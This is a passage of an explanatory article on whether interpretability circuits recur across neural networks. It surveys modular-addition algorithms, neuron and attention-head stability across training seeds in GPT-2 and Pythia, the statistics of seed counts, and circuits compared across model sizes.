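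All 100 networks matched both earlier descriptions, so a researcher who checked only those properties would have concluded that every run had learned the same circuit. The new explanation fitted only about half of the networks. Interventions might not have exposed this mistake either. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network they knew the coset explanation could not fit, they got results in the same direction.

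Their account explains much of the variation that had seemed arbitrary. A complete circuit for the standard representation needs at least 25 neurons, while one for the other representation of the same size needs at least 100. Ranking the representations of S5 by the size of the smallest set of vectors each needs gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learned them in the earlier study. Nobody can yet predict which representations a given seed will produce, but the frequencies over many seeds look fairly predictable.

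### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition is the simplest of these tasks, and researchers disagree about it too. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and found two algorithms. Both begin by spacing the numbers evenly around a circle. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the numbers 0 to 4 sit at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, so 3 is the point (−0.81, −0.59) and 4 is the point (0.31, −0.95).

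The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the angles. A network has no direct way to do this, but it can use the trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles:

- cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B = (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) ≈ −0.81
- sin(A + B) = sin A·cos B + cos A·sin B = (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) ≈ 0.59

The result, (−0.81, 0.59), is the point at 144 degrees, which represents the number 2. The network scores each candidate by how closely its point lines up with this one.

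The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 3 and 4 is (−0.25, −0.77), which lies inside the circle in the direction of 252 degrees. The other pairs that add up to 2 are 1 + 1 and 0 + 2, and both have midpoints at 72 degrees. That is the opposite direction, so all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

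It does this by doubling the midpoint's angle, because twice 72 and twice 252 degrees both come to 144 degrees, the angle of the number 2. The doubling works because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. For the midpoint of 3 and 4, |−0.25| − |−0.77| is −0.52, and the same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.35. The point (−0.52, 0.35) is at about 146 degrees, closest to the number 2. Zhong and colleagues found more complicated versions of this step in their trained networks.

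The clock must multiply one input by the other, while the pizza needs only addition and absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. The algorithms also score a candidate answer *c* differently. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the clock's score is cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The pizza's score is the clock's multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 3 + 4, that distance is 0.81.

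| Candidate answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.65 |

The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair of inputs. The pizza's score falls as the inputs' points get farther apart on the circle. It is 1 for 1 + 1 and 0.81 for 3 + 4, but only 0.31 for 0 + 2, whose points are almost opposite, so their midpoint is near the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. On a second circle that moves 144 degrees for each number, 0 and 2 are only 72 degrees apart, and the score for 0 + 2 rises to 0.81. In one of Zhong's pizza networks, accuracy was 32.8 per cent with a single circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

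### Which settings produce which algorithm

Zhong and colleagues controlled whether networks learned the pizza or the clock algorithm by varying what they called the attention rate. At a rate of 1 the network has ordinary attention, and at 0 it attends equally to every position regardless of the inputs. Constant attention can only add the inputs, whereas ordinary attention lets one input scale another, which provides the multiplication that the clock needs. As the rate rose, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched at a higher attention rate, which the team attributed to the linear layers becoming stronger relative to attention.

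Two measures distinguish the pizza networks from the clock networks. Gradient symmetricity compares how the output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs, and it is close to 1 for pizza networks. Distance irrelevance is low when the score of the right answer depends on the gap between the inputs, as it does in pizza networks. It was 0.17 for a typical pizza network and 0.85 for a typical clock network.

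The two algorithms describe only some of the runs. By a strict criterion, 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The others formed lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later work. Many of the networks counted had unusual, partly constant attention, so these shares don't show how often an ordinary transformer would avoid circles.

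### Whether the two algorithms are really different

Clock and pizza became the standard counterexample to universality because the same data and nearly the same network could produce two different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both carry out the same general procedure but represent their data differently. The procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and combining several circles leaves one. Chance largely determines which circles a network uses, but the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

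In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, claiming that the clock does not arise naturally in these networks. They argue that earlier work compared the wrong things because it interpreted individual neurons and weights. They instead grouped all the first-layer neurons that use the same circle and studied the shape that the group's activations trace over every input pair.

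They start from the formula for what a first-layer neuron computes before the non-linearity, which is approximately cos(2π*fa*/*n* + φ₁) + cos(2π*fb*/*n* + φ₂), where *n* is the modulus, *f* identifies the circle, and φ₁ and φ₂ are shifts set by training. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron of a group, the group's activations depend on only two numbers, the coordinates of the sum of the two input points. The activations then form a flat disc, which is the pizza's geometry. If the shifts are unrelated, the activations depend on each point separately and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case can produce the clock's circle.

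The team therefore needed to measure the shifts. A neuron with equal shifts responds most strongly when *a* equals *b*, so they recorded which input pair activated each neuron most and compared the distributions of these pairs across architectures. They trained transformers with ordinary attention, transformers with constant attention, MLPs that receive the sum of the two inputs, and MLPs that receive the inputs side by side. The number of networks is unclear because the main text gives 703 in total and an appendix gives 703 of each kind.

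The two kinds of transformer were very similar. They were 0.02 to 0.03 apart on a measure of distance between distributions, where zero means identical, while each was 0.17 to 0.21 from the MLPs with side-by-side inputs. The team also downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the circle the team examined in each network, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation, so the published clock network also had a disc.

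Another test covered networks of one to three layers, with 100 seeds for each design. It identified each shape by counting its loops, since a disc has none, a circle has one and a torus has two. Both kinds of transformer mostly formed discs in the first layer and discs or circles afterwards. The MLPs with side-by-side inputs formed a torus and then a circle. The team argues that all of these networks compute the same map from a torus to a circle in different ways, and that the disc is a flattened torus.

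The disc in the published clock network is strong evidence that the original description of its first layer was wrong. The evidence is weaker that ordinary and constant attention lead to the same algorithm. When the team recalculated gradient symmetricity, the two kinds of transformer were 0.78 apart, which their own table labels a very strong difference. They reply, correctly, that neither of Zhong's measures separates the two in every case, but two groups can overlap and still differ. They also report that some neurons in transformers with ordinary attention carry an extra wave in *a* + *b*, the quantity the clock computes, so attention seems to do a little of the multiplication.

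Output scores can't identify the algorithm either. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for every seed under every learning rule it tested, well into the clock's range. But the MLPs with side-by-side inputs also score high on this measure and form a torus in the first layer. A good fit to the clock's formula isn't enough, because that formula explains 81 per cent of the variance in artificial scores generated by the pizza.

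Much of the disagreement is about how much detail has to carry over. All the networks in the December study place numbers on several circles and combine the evidence from them. Only some are equally confident whatever the gap between the inputs, and someone trying to predict where a network will make mistakes would need to know whether it is one of them.

### What this implies for language models

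The small networks may vary more from run to run than language models do, because with a prime modulus every circle works equally well. With ordinary numbers, decimal notation makes some periods more useful than others. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that language models from different families represent numbers with waves of the same dominant frequencies, as we would expect if the task favored certain frequencies.

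*Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that models with similar number representations can still differ fundamentally in how those representations function. In models trained on addition from scratch, the way the text was split into tokens determined whether wave-like representations appeared. This matters in practice because developers often change the tokenizer between models.

A circuit found in a small network may also differ from the one a larger network uses for the same problem. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports an encouraging case, in which a transformer trained on a more complicated arithmetic task contained a neuron that almost exactly matched the known formula for modular addition. But Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, seems to work differently. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), which draws on work by Feucht and colleagues, the model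 answers "What month is six months after August?" with the same base-10 circuit it uses for ordinary addition. A network trained only on months would have no such circuit to reuse. A language model learns many tasks at once, and its solution to one can depend on what it has learned for the others.

If two language models contained circuits that looked alike but worked differently, researchers would have much less chance of noticing than they do with small arithmetic networks. The disputes over permutations and modular addition lasted for years even though researchers knew the exact task, could test every input and could train hundreds of copies. Wu and colleagues discovered that their explanation failed for half their networks only because they could compare it with an exact calculation of accuracy. Nobody has specified exactly what a language model should do with an arbitrary sentence, and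 nobody can test every sentence.

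## The same language model trained many times

Researchers can train a language model many times, changing only the random seed, and see which of its parts recur. Several groups have done this with models of up to a few hundred million weights. Changing only the seed is the mildest test of whether a circuit recurs, so the results give a rough upper limit on how much similarity to expect between models that also differ in other ways.

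### Neurons that five copies of GPT-2 share

In an early study, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared single neurons across five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and recorded the activations of every neuron in the MLP layers. For each neuron in the first copy, they searched each of the other copies for the neuron whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

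A search over tens of thousands of candidates will find some correlation by chance. The team therefore repeated the search with the neurons of each layer replaced by random mixtures of those neurons, and subtracted the best correlation in this second search from the best in the first. If a neuron's best match had a correlation of 0.75 and the best random mixture had 0.15, the excess would be 0.60. They called a neuron universal if its excess, averaged over the four other copies, was above 0.5, and acknowledged that this threshold was arbitrary.

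Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, about 1.3 per cent, and the share in Pythia-160M was almost the same. The share in GPT-2 small was 4.16 per cent, and the difference surprised the team. Most of the neurons that passed were easy to interpret. Some fire on a particular letter, one fires when the previous token contains a comma, and one fires in medical text. The neurons that passed are usually silent and occasionally very active, as we would expect of neurons that each represent one specific thing.

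How closely a neuron was matched also varied little from copy to copy. The gap between its best-matching and worst-matching copies averaged 0.05 over all neurons and about 0.1 over the universal ones. So a neuron that turns up in a second training run will probably turn up in a third.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training. The share of neurons classed as universal rose from 4.74 per cent a quarter of the way through to 5.71 per cent at three quarters. This share depends heavily on the threshold. Three quarters of the way through, it was 11.33 per cent with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41 per cent with a threshold of 0.6.

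They also report that setting the universal neurons' outputs to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while doing the same to all the other neurons changed them very little. Taken literally, the second finding would mean that GPT-2 small hardly uses about 94 per cent of its MLP neurons. This is hard to believe, and the result needs independent replication before anyone builds on it.

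The low shares don't show that the models represent different things. A neuron can respond to several unrelated features, like the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars, so two runs may represent the same features but divide them among their neurons differently. Comparing attention heads is a better test of whether circuits carry over, because most known circuits in language models consist of attention heads.

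### How to match heads between runs

Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 models of their own, in 26 configurations, to study attention heads. Twenty-four small configurations cover every combination of depth (2, 4 or 8 layers), heads per layer (8 or 16), architecture (with MLP layers or attention only) and optimiser (Adam or its variant AdamW). The other two are GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, with each optimiser. The team trained 50 copies of each small configuration on 2 billion tokens and five copies of each GPT-2 small configuration on 9 billion.

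They compared heads by their attention patterns. A head's pattern on a given text is a table of how much each token attends to itself and to every earlier token. The tokens are the same in every run, so researchers can compare tables from two runs directly, without undoing any rotation of the residual stream.

The comparison starts from one run, the anchor, and one of its heads, *h*. For each prompt, the team flattened the attention tables of *h* and of a head in another run into two lists of numbers, and computed their cosine similarity. This is 1 when the two patterns are proportional and 0 when they never put weight in the same place. They averaged the result over 100 prompts, did the same for every head in the same layer of the other run, and kept the highest average. Finally they averaged these best matches over all the other runs:

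S(*h*) = 1/(*N* − 1) · Σₙ maxⱼ [ 1/*P* · Σₚ cos(*A*ₕ(*p*), *A*ₙⱼ(*p*)) ]

*N* is the number of runs, *n* indexes the runs other than the anchor, *j* indexes the heads in the matching layer of run *n*, *P* is the number of prompts, and *A*(*p*) is a head's flattened pattern on prompt *p*.

Suppose there are four runs with three heads per layer, and run A is the anchor. The table gives invented similarities, averaged over prompts, between one head in run A and the heads in the same layer of the other runs.

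| Other run | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The head's stability is (0.85 + 0.60 + 0.95)/3, or 0.80. Its partner is head 2 in run B and head 1 in run D, but the different numbering doesn't affect the score because the method takes the maximum over the heads in each run. The average hides the fact that the head has no close partner in run C, since a head with a partner at exactly 0.80 in every run would get the same score. The method also allows two heads in the anchor run to be matched to the same partner. If run A had two previous-token heads and run B had only one, both heads in run A could still score close to 1.

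### The dip in the middle layers

In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer and MLPs, trained with Adam, the average stability of the heads fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the last layer. The same pattern appeared across the deeper configurations. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the network, and the gap between the most and least stable layers widened with depth.

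One possible explanation is that the same heads exist in both runs but in different layers. Bali and colleagues tested this by letting each head match any head in any layer of the other run. Scores rose slightly, as expected with more candidates, but the dip remained. Most heads still had their best match at the same depth, though middle-layer heads more often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

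This is a problem for interpretability, because a circuit that runs through the middle of the network would be less likely to reappear in another training run than one at either end. But some of the dip could come from how the team measured stability.

Their own data give one reason for caution. They also compared the heads within each layer of a single run, and found that heads in the same early or late layer resemble one another, while those in the middle layers are more distinctive. If all eight heads in layer 1 have nearly the same pattern, each will have an excellent match in every other run, whether or not any particular role recurs. A distinctive head can match well only if the other run contains its counterpart. The study has no baseline like Gurnee's to show how well a head would match by chance. One remedy would be to subtract from each head's match score its similarity to an arbitrary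 head in the same layer of the other run.

The score also has a minimum above zero, which shrinks as the text gets longer. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the table is the same for every head. A head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the current token agree only on that row, so their cosine similarity is 1/3 on a three-token text, 0.2 on five tokens and 0.02 on 50.

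When Bali and colleagues lengthened their prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, stability fell sharply. They attribute this to the greater variety of interactions between tokens in longer prompts. That is plausible, but the falling floor would also lower the scores.

### Attention patterns are not functions

Attention patterns leave out what a head copies, so two heads with identical patterns could still do different things. For example, both could attend to the previous token, with one recording which word it was and the other recording only whether it was a noun. Their stability would be 1.0, but an induction head that relies on the first could not use the second.

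Cosine similarity can also make two different heads look alike. Gurnee and colleagues describe neurons that in effect switch a head on or off by controlling how strongly it attends to the first token of the text. An inactive head attends to that token. Suppose two heads are inactive at nine positions out of ten and attend to completely different tokens at the tenth. If each puts all its attention on one token at a time, the cosine similarity of their attention patterns is 0.9, even though they differ at the only position where they are active.

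Settling the matter would take interventions in both runs, and Bali and colleagues ablated heads only in the anchor run, for a different purpose.

### Whether unstable heads matter more

To find out whether the heads that fail to recur are important, the team set each head's output to zero and measured the rise in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, on 100 prompts. Within each layer, they then correlated the heads' stability with this rise. In deeper layers the correlation tended to be negative, meaning that removing an unstable head tended to raise perplexity more than removing a stable one.

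If this holds, it is the most worrying result in the paper, because the heads that a researcher would most want to understand would be the least likely to exist in the next model. The evidence is thin. Bali and colleagues themselves describe the correlations for individual layers as "small and somewhat noisy". In a layer with eight heads, the correlation is based on only eight points, so it has to exceed about 0.7 in absolute value before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

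The paper appeared in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The abstract on the conference's site still lists the importance of unstable heads in deeper layers among the main findings. In their lay summary on the same site, Bali and colleagues more cautiously report the effect only "in some deeper layers", which fits their data better.

The pattern may also arise because distinctive heads are both more important and less stable. Deleting such a head does more damage because no near-duplicate can take over, and the head scores lower on stability for the reason given above.

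### The effect of weight decay

The most practical result is that heads were more stable across runs when models were trained with AdamW rather than Adam. AdamW is a version of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights, shrinking each one slightly at every training step so that only weights the data keep reinforcing stay large. The gain in stability was clear in the 8-layer models with MLPs, in GPT-2 small and in all the attention-only models, but small in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. Perplexity on held-out text barely changed, so AdamW seems to improve stability without making predictions worse.

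According to the appendix, the AdamW runs used a weight decay of 0.1 and the Adam runs used none. The experiment therefore compares training with and without weight decay more than it compares two optimisers. For GPT-2 small, the learning rate was also twice as high with AdamW, so either change could have caused the improvement in that model. The small models used one learning rate throughout, so a difference in learning rate can't explain the result for the 8-layer models.

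Bali and colleagues think that weight decay helps by stopping weights from growing. They observed that layers with larger query weights tend to have less stable heads. Their 2-layer models provide almost no evidence for this, since seven of the eight configurations have a correlation of exactly −1.0, but a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. In the 8-layer models the correlation ranges from −0.03 to −0.84, and in GPT-2 small it is −0.51 with Adam and −0.82 with AdamW. These correlations are all negative, but their strength varies too much to establish that weight growth is the cause of the instability.

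The idea is still worth testing in larger models. How consistently a circuit recurs may depend partly on choices that developers make for other reasons. A developer who wants interpretability findings to hold across training runs could choose a training recipe partly for how consistently circuits recur under it.

### Is the residual stream more stable?

Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, which heads write into, is much more similar across runs than the heads are. They suggest this explains why separate runs predict equally well even though their heads differ.

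They compared streams using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA builds a table for each model of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, then measures how well the two models' tables agree. Two models score highly if both have similar activations for inputs 1 and 2 and different activations for input 3, whatever coordinates they use. Rotating a stream or scaling it uniformly doesn't change the score, so CKA suits streams that may differ by a rotation.

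A CKA of 0.9 cannot be compared directly with a cosine similarity of 0.7, however. The head score measures whether one component has a counterpart, while CKA measures whether the overall arrangement of inputs is alike, and a model can lose a head without much change to that arrangement. The outlier coordinates described earlier could also inflate the CKA score. If every run has a few coordinates many times larger than the rest, they will dominate the distances between activations, and two streams may agree well on those and poorly on everything else. Bali and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that CKA can mislead.

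A fairer comparison would apply the same measure to the heads and the stream. The team could compute CKA on the combined output of all the heads in a layer and report each score relative to that of untrained models. Until somebody does this, the relative stability of the stream is a reasonable hypothesis with some support. Even if confirmed, it would be of limited use by itself, because a circuit depends on particular directions in the stream, and those can differ between runs even when the overall geometry is similar.

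### Fifty runs of Pythia

Most other evidence on retraining comes from the Pythia models, a suite that the research group EleutherAI released with its training data and snapshots saved during training. For most purposes, the original suite had one run at each size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. With the originals, this gives ten runs per size and fifty in all, each with 154 snapshots.

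Each new seed changes both the starting weights and the way the training text is shuffled and cut into sequences, so no two runs see quite the same sequences. *Start Making Sense(s)*, which uses these runs, describes them as trained on identical batches, which appears to be a mistake. A feature that recurs across these runs does so despite both sources of randomness, but a difference between runs could come from either one.

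Models of the same size trained from different seeds had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and simple classifiers trained on their activations recovered grammatical and semantic information about equally well. Their individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and found that it was about 0.5 by the end of training. On questions with four options, and with answers spread evenly among them, two models would choose the same answer about 62 per cent of the time. Two runs can therefore have the same accuracy but get different questions right, so some of the computation behind their answers presumably differs too.

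Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model (410 million weights), had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with accuracy more than two standard deviations below the average for that size. Their weight statistics began to deviate long before their test scores dropped. No other model size had such outliers.

### When previous-token heads appear, and where

Trott used nine of these runs at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights) to study previous-token heads, which supply induction heads with their information. At 16 points in training, he ran each model on sentences from ten short English stories and calculated the share of each head's attention that went to the token just before the current one.

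In every run, heads specialised in attending to the previous token around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Trott plotted the highest previous-token attention of any head against training time. The average correlation between the curves of two runs was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, this attention rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and the strongest heads attended more to the previous token.

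These correlations are less remarkable than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly, even if one rises somewhat later. The early snapshots are also spaced at doubling intervals, so the timing of the rise is known only roughly. The curves do agree, but only to within about a factor of two in training time.

The position of previous-token heads varied more between runs than their timing did. In the 14-million-weight model, which has six layers, the strongest of these heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, they showed only some tendency to peak in the middle layers. When Trott divided each head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one, the findings on timing held but the findings on position changed. He concludes that these heads are systematic in when they appear but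 not in where.

This kind of negative result is more useful because it shows a researcher how widely to search. Someone with a new copy of Pythia-14M would need to look for a previous-token head in two layers, because a layer number from another run may not hold. But Trott measured only attention, so the objection to Bali's scores applies here too.

### Heads that help with word senses

*Start Making Sense(s)*, by Pamela Rivière and Trott, studies a more complicated task, using context to work out what an ambiguous word means. For example, "lamb" means an animal in "friendly lamb" and meat in "marinated lamb". People had rated how closely related the meanings of such words were in pairs of sentences, and the researchers tested how well the distance between a model's internal vectors for the word predicted the ratings. Distances in Pythia-14M explained about 15 per cent of the variation in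 the ratings, and distances in Pythia-410M explained about 52 per cent.

They then looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning. In the standard release of Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 did this, and their attention to that word rose at about the same point in training as the model's performance. When they added words between the modifier and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attended to "friendly". The other attended to "of", so it was mostly a previous-token head.

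Disabling both heads by setting the matrices that direct their attention to zero damaged the model's handling of word senses more than disabling two other heads in the same layer. In Pythia-410M, the effect of disabling six such heads was about thirty times smaller, perhaps because that model has 384 heads and several may do overlapping work.

Rivière and Trott repeated the attention measurements, but not the ablations, on nine other runs of Pythia-14M. The timing agreed again, with the largest changes between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every run. The head that attended most to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. They interpret this as a sign that different mechanisms can produce the same ability.

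That interpretation goes further than the data. A head in layer 4 may do the same thing as its counterpart in layer 3, and without ablations in the other runs, nobody knows whether either head is needed there. The finding may also not be independent of Trott's. In the original test sentences, the disambiguating word comes directly before the noun, so a plain previous-token head would score well on them, as one of the two heads in the standard release did. Both studies used the same nine runs and found the same split between layers 3 and 4, so they may well have measured the same heads.

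### What a number of seeds can prove

A circuit found in nine runs out of nine could still be missing from a fair number of others. If one run in ten lacked it, the chance that nine independent runs all had it would be 0.9 to the ninth power, or 39 per cent.

To turn this into a bound, let *q* be the share of runs that lack the circuit. The chance that *n* independent runs all have it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

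*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs checked, all with the circuit | Share of runs that could still lack it |
|---|---|
| 4 | up to 53 per cent |
| 9 | up to 28 per cent |
| 10 | up to 26 per cent |
| 50 | up to 6 per cent |
| 299 | up to 1 per cent |

The first row is there because the run in which a researcher discovered a circuit doesn't count as a test, since that run was bound to contain the circuit. Five copies of GPT-2 small therefore provide only four tests of a circuit found in one of them, and even if all four succeed, the circuit could be missing from half of all such models. Bali's 50 copies likewise provide 49 tests, though using 49 instead of 50 barely changes the bound. Trott defined previous-token heads without reference to any one run, so all nine of his runs count.

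Mixed results are just as imprecise. If the word-sense head was in layer 3 in five of nine runs, the true share of runs with the head there could be anywhere from about 21 to 86 per cent. We can conclude that both positions are common, but not which is more common.

The formula requires a yes-or-no result for each run, which many studies don't report. A stability of 0.70 does not mean that 70 per cent of runs contain the head. To apply the bound to Bali's data, someone would have to choose a similarity threshold above which a head counts as present, preferably based on interventions and before looking at the results.

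It also assumes that the runs are independent draws from the population the researcher cares about. This assumption fails if, for example, all the runs read the text in the same order. Then 50 seeds sample 50 sets of starting weights but only one text order, and an effect of that order would look universal. The PolyPythias runs avoid this problem by varying both the starting weights and the text order.

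Choosing the right population is harder, as the two failed Pythia runs illustrate. None of the 40 runs at the four smaller sizes was an outlier, so anyone who treated them as a sample of Pythia models in general would have concluded that at most 7 per cent of runs fail in this way. At the next size up, two of the ten runs did. The bound was correct for a mixture of the smaller sizes but gave no information about the larger one. Similarly, finding a circuit in all 50 copies of an 8-layer model would not show whether it exists in an 80-layer model.

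More runs of large models would help, but they are expensive. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of computing costs. They mention another team that trained ten copies of Llama-2-7B, a model about 17 times larger, on 210 billion tokens each. Even if a circuit turned up in all ten, the bound would still be 26 per cent. As of 2025, outsiders could not check whether one did, because the team had not released the snapshots it analysed.

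## Circuits compared across different language models

Retrained copies of one model differ only by chance, but language models from different developers usually differ in size, training text, tokenizer, architecture and training recipe all at once. Finding the same circuit in several of these models is therefore a harder test than finding it again after a change of seed. Such comparisons are good evidence of how widespread a circuit is, and researchers who hope to learn about a closed model from an open-weight one depend on them.

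Comparisons between language models rarely show why a circuit is present or absent. Suppose model A has a circuit that model B lacks, and B has twice as many layers, a different tokenizer and more computer code in its training text. Any of these differences could be the reason, and so could the random seed, since a second copy of A trained with a different seed might also lack the circuit. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one respect, with several copies of each, which few can afford for large models. A shared circuit is just as hard to explain. Most language models are transformers that learn to predict the next token from overlapping collections of web text, so the circuit may come from the architecture, the text, or the task having only one good solution.

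### Induction heads in models of many sizes

The induction head is the best-documented example of a widespread circuit. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in models of every size with more than one layer, during a short period early in training that shows up as a bump in the training loss.

The models acquire most of their in-context learning in the same period of training. The measure of in-context learning is a model's loss at the 500th token of a text minus its loss at the 50th. For example, a model with a loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th scores −0.4. A more negative score means that the earlier text improves the model's predictions more.

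In small attention-only models, Olsson's ablations tied most in-context learning to induction heads. In small models with MLPs, the ablations gave strong evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only medium evidence that they account for most of it. For large models, the team instead argued that the relevant measurements change smoothly with model size, so the simplest explanation is that the mechanism stays the same. But the measurements would also change smoothly if larger models gradually added other mechanisms alongside induction heads, so this argument is weaker evidence than the ablations.

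These results concern the heads' behaviour, so the mechanism behind it could still vary between models. But unlike most comparisons of released models, the study also varied the architecture, which gave some indication of why induction heads appear.

### The same steps, carried out by different heads

An induction head needs only one other attention head to work. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied larger circuits in the Pythia models, which share an architecture and training data and differ mainly in size. They chose four tasks simple enough for small models to perform.

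| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | Any number above 32 |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |

The researchers tested performance on models of up to 12 billion weights and searched for circuits in those with 70 million to 2.8 billion, at each of the 154 training snapshots. They used gradients to estimate how much the output would worsen if each connection carried the wrong information. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance while everything else ran on a corrupted prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink.

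Models of different sizes learned the tasks after similar amounts of text. Most acquired induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, in line with Olsson's result. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

Tigges and colleagues then worked out how Pythia-160M, trained on 300 billion tokens, solves the first task. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer attention away from "John" in the name-mover heads, which attend to "Mary" instead and copy it. Copy suppression heads also lower the probability of the repeated name.

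Different heads did these jobs at different points in training. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. On the greater-than task, the model's main successor head, which raises the probability of the next item in a sequence, stopped doing this towards the end of training, just as a head six layers later started. The model's performance stayed about the same.

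To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, the team identified the relevant heads again at each snapshot and measured how much the model relied on each step. They overwrote the heads responsible for a step and divided the drop in performance by the drop from overwriting every component that could have affected the same place. If overwriting the S-inhibition heads reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by 2.1 and overwriting all the earlier components reduced it by 3.0, the score would be 70 per cent. The scores were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the name-mover and copy suppression heads. The scores did not shift dramatically when heads changed roles, and they were also high in the larger models.

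This is good evidence that an algorithm's steps can stay the same when different heads take them over. Its limits come mostly from the test's design. The team took the steps from the finished Pythia-160M and checked for them elsewhere, so another model could pass while also relying on a route they hadn't measured. They did find that the larger models use duplicate-token heads, another way to detect the repeated name, which Pythia-160M doesn't use. The heads also changed within single training runs, where new heads could take over an algorithm the model already had. The comparison across sizes is better evidence on whether separate runs arrive at the same algorithm, but it covers only one family of models trained on the same data.

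Tigges and colleagues found a bigger difference between Pythia models and GPT-2 small, where other researchers first described the circuit, than within the Pythia family. Copy suppression heads make GPT-2 small worse at the task by lowering the probability of the correct name, but they help Pythia models by lowering the probability of the wrong one. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

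Knowledge of which components make up a circuit would carry over less well than knowledge of the steps it performs. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and average circuit size, depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues also compared each circuit's components at different points in training, dividing the number shared by two versions of the circuit by the number that appeared in either. If a ten-component circuit replaces two of its components, the overlap is 8 out of 12, or 0.67. Overlap was generally higher and steadier in larger models, though the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. They warn that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, might not show the same stability.

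### Two code models

In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared two models from different developers that specialise in writing code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on Python and Rust. Testing each model on both programming languages can separate effects of the language from differences between the models. Programming languages also suit this comparison because their grammar supplies a fixed list of constructs, of which he could test 58 in Python and 57 in Rust.

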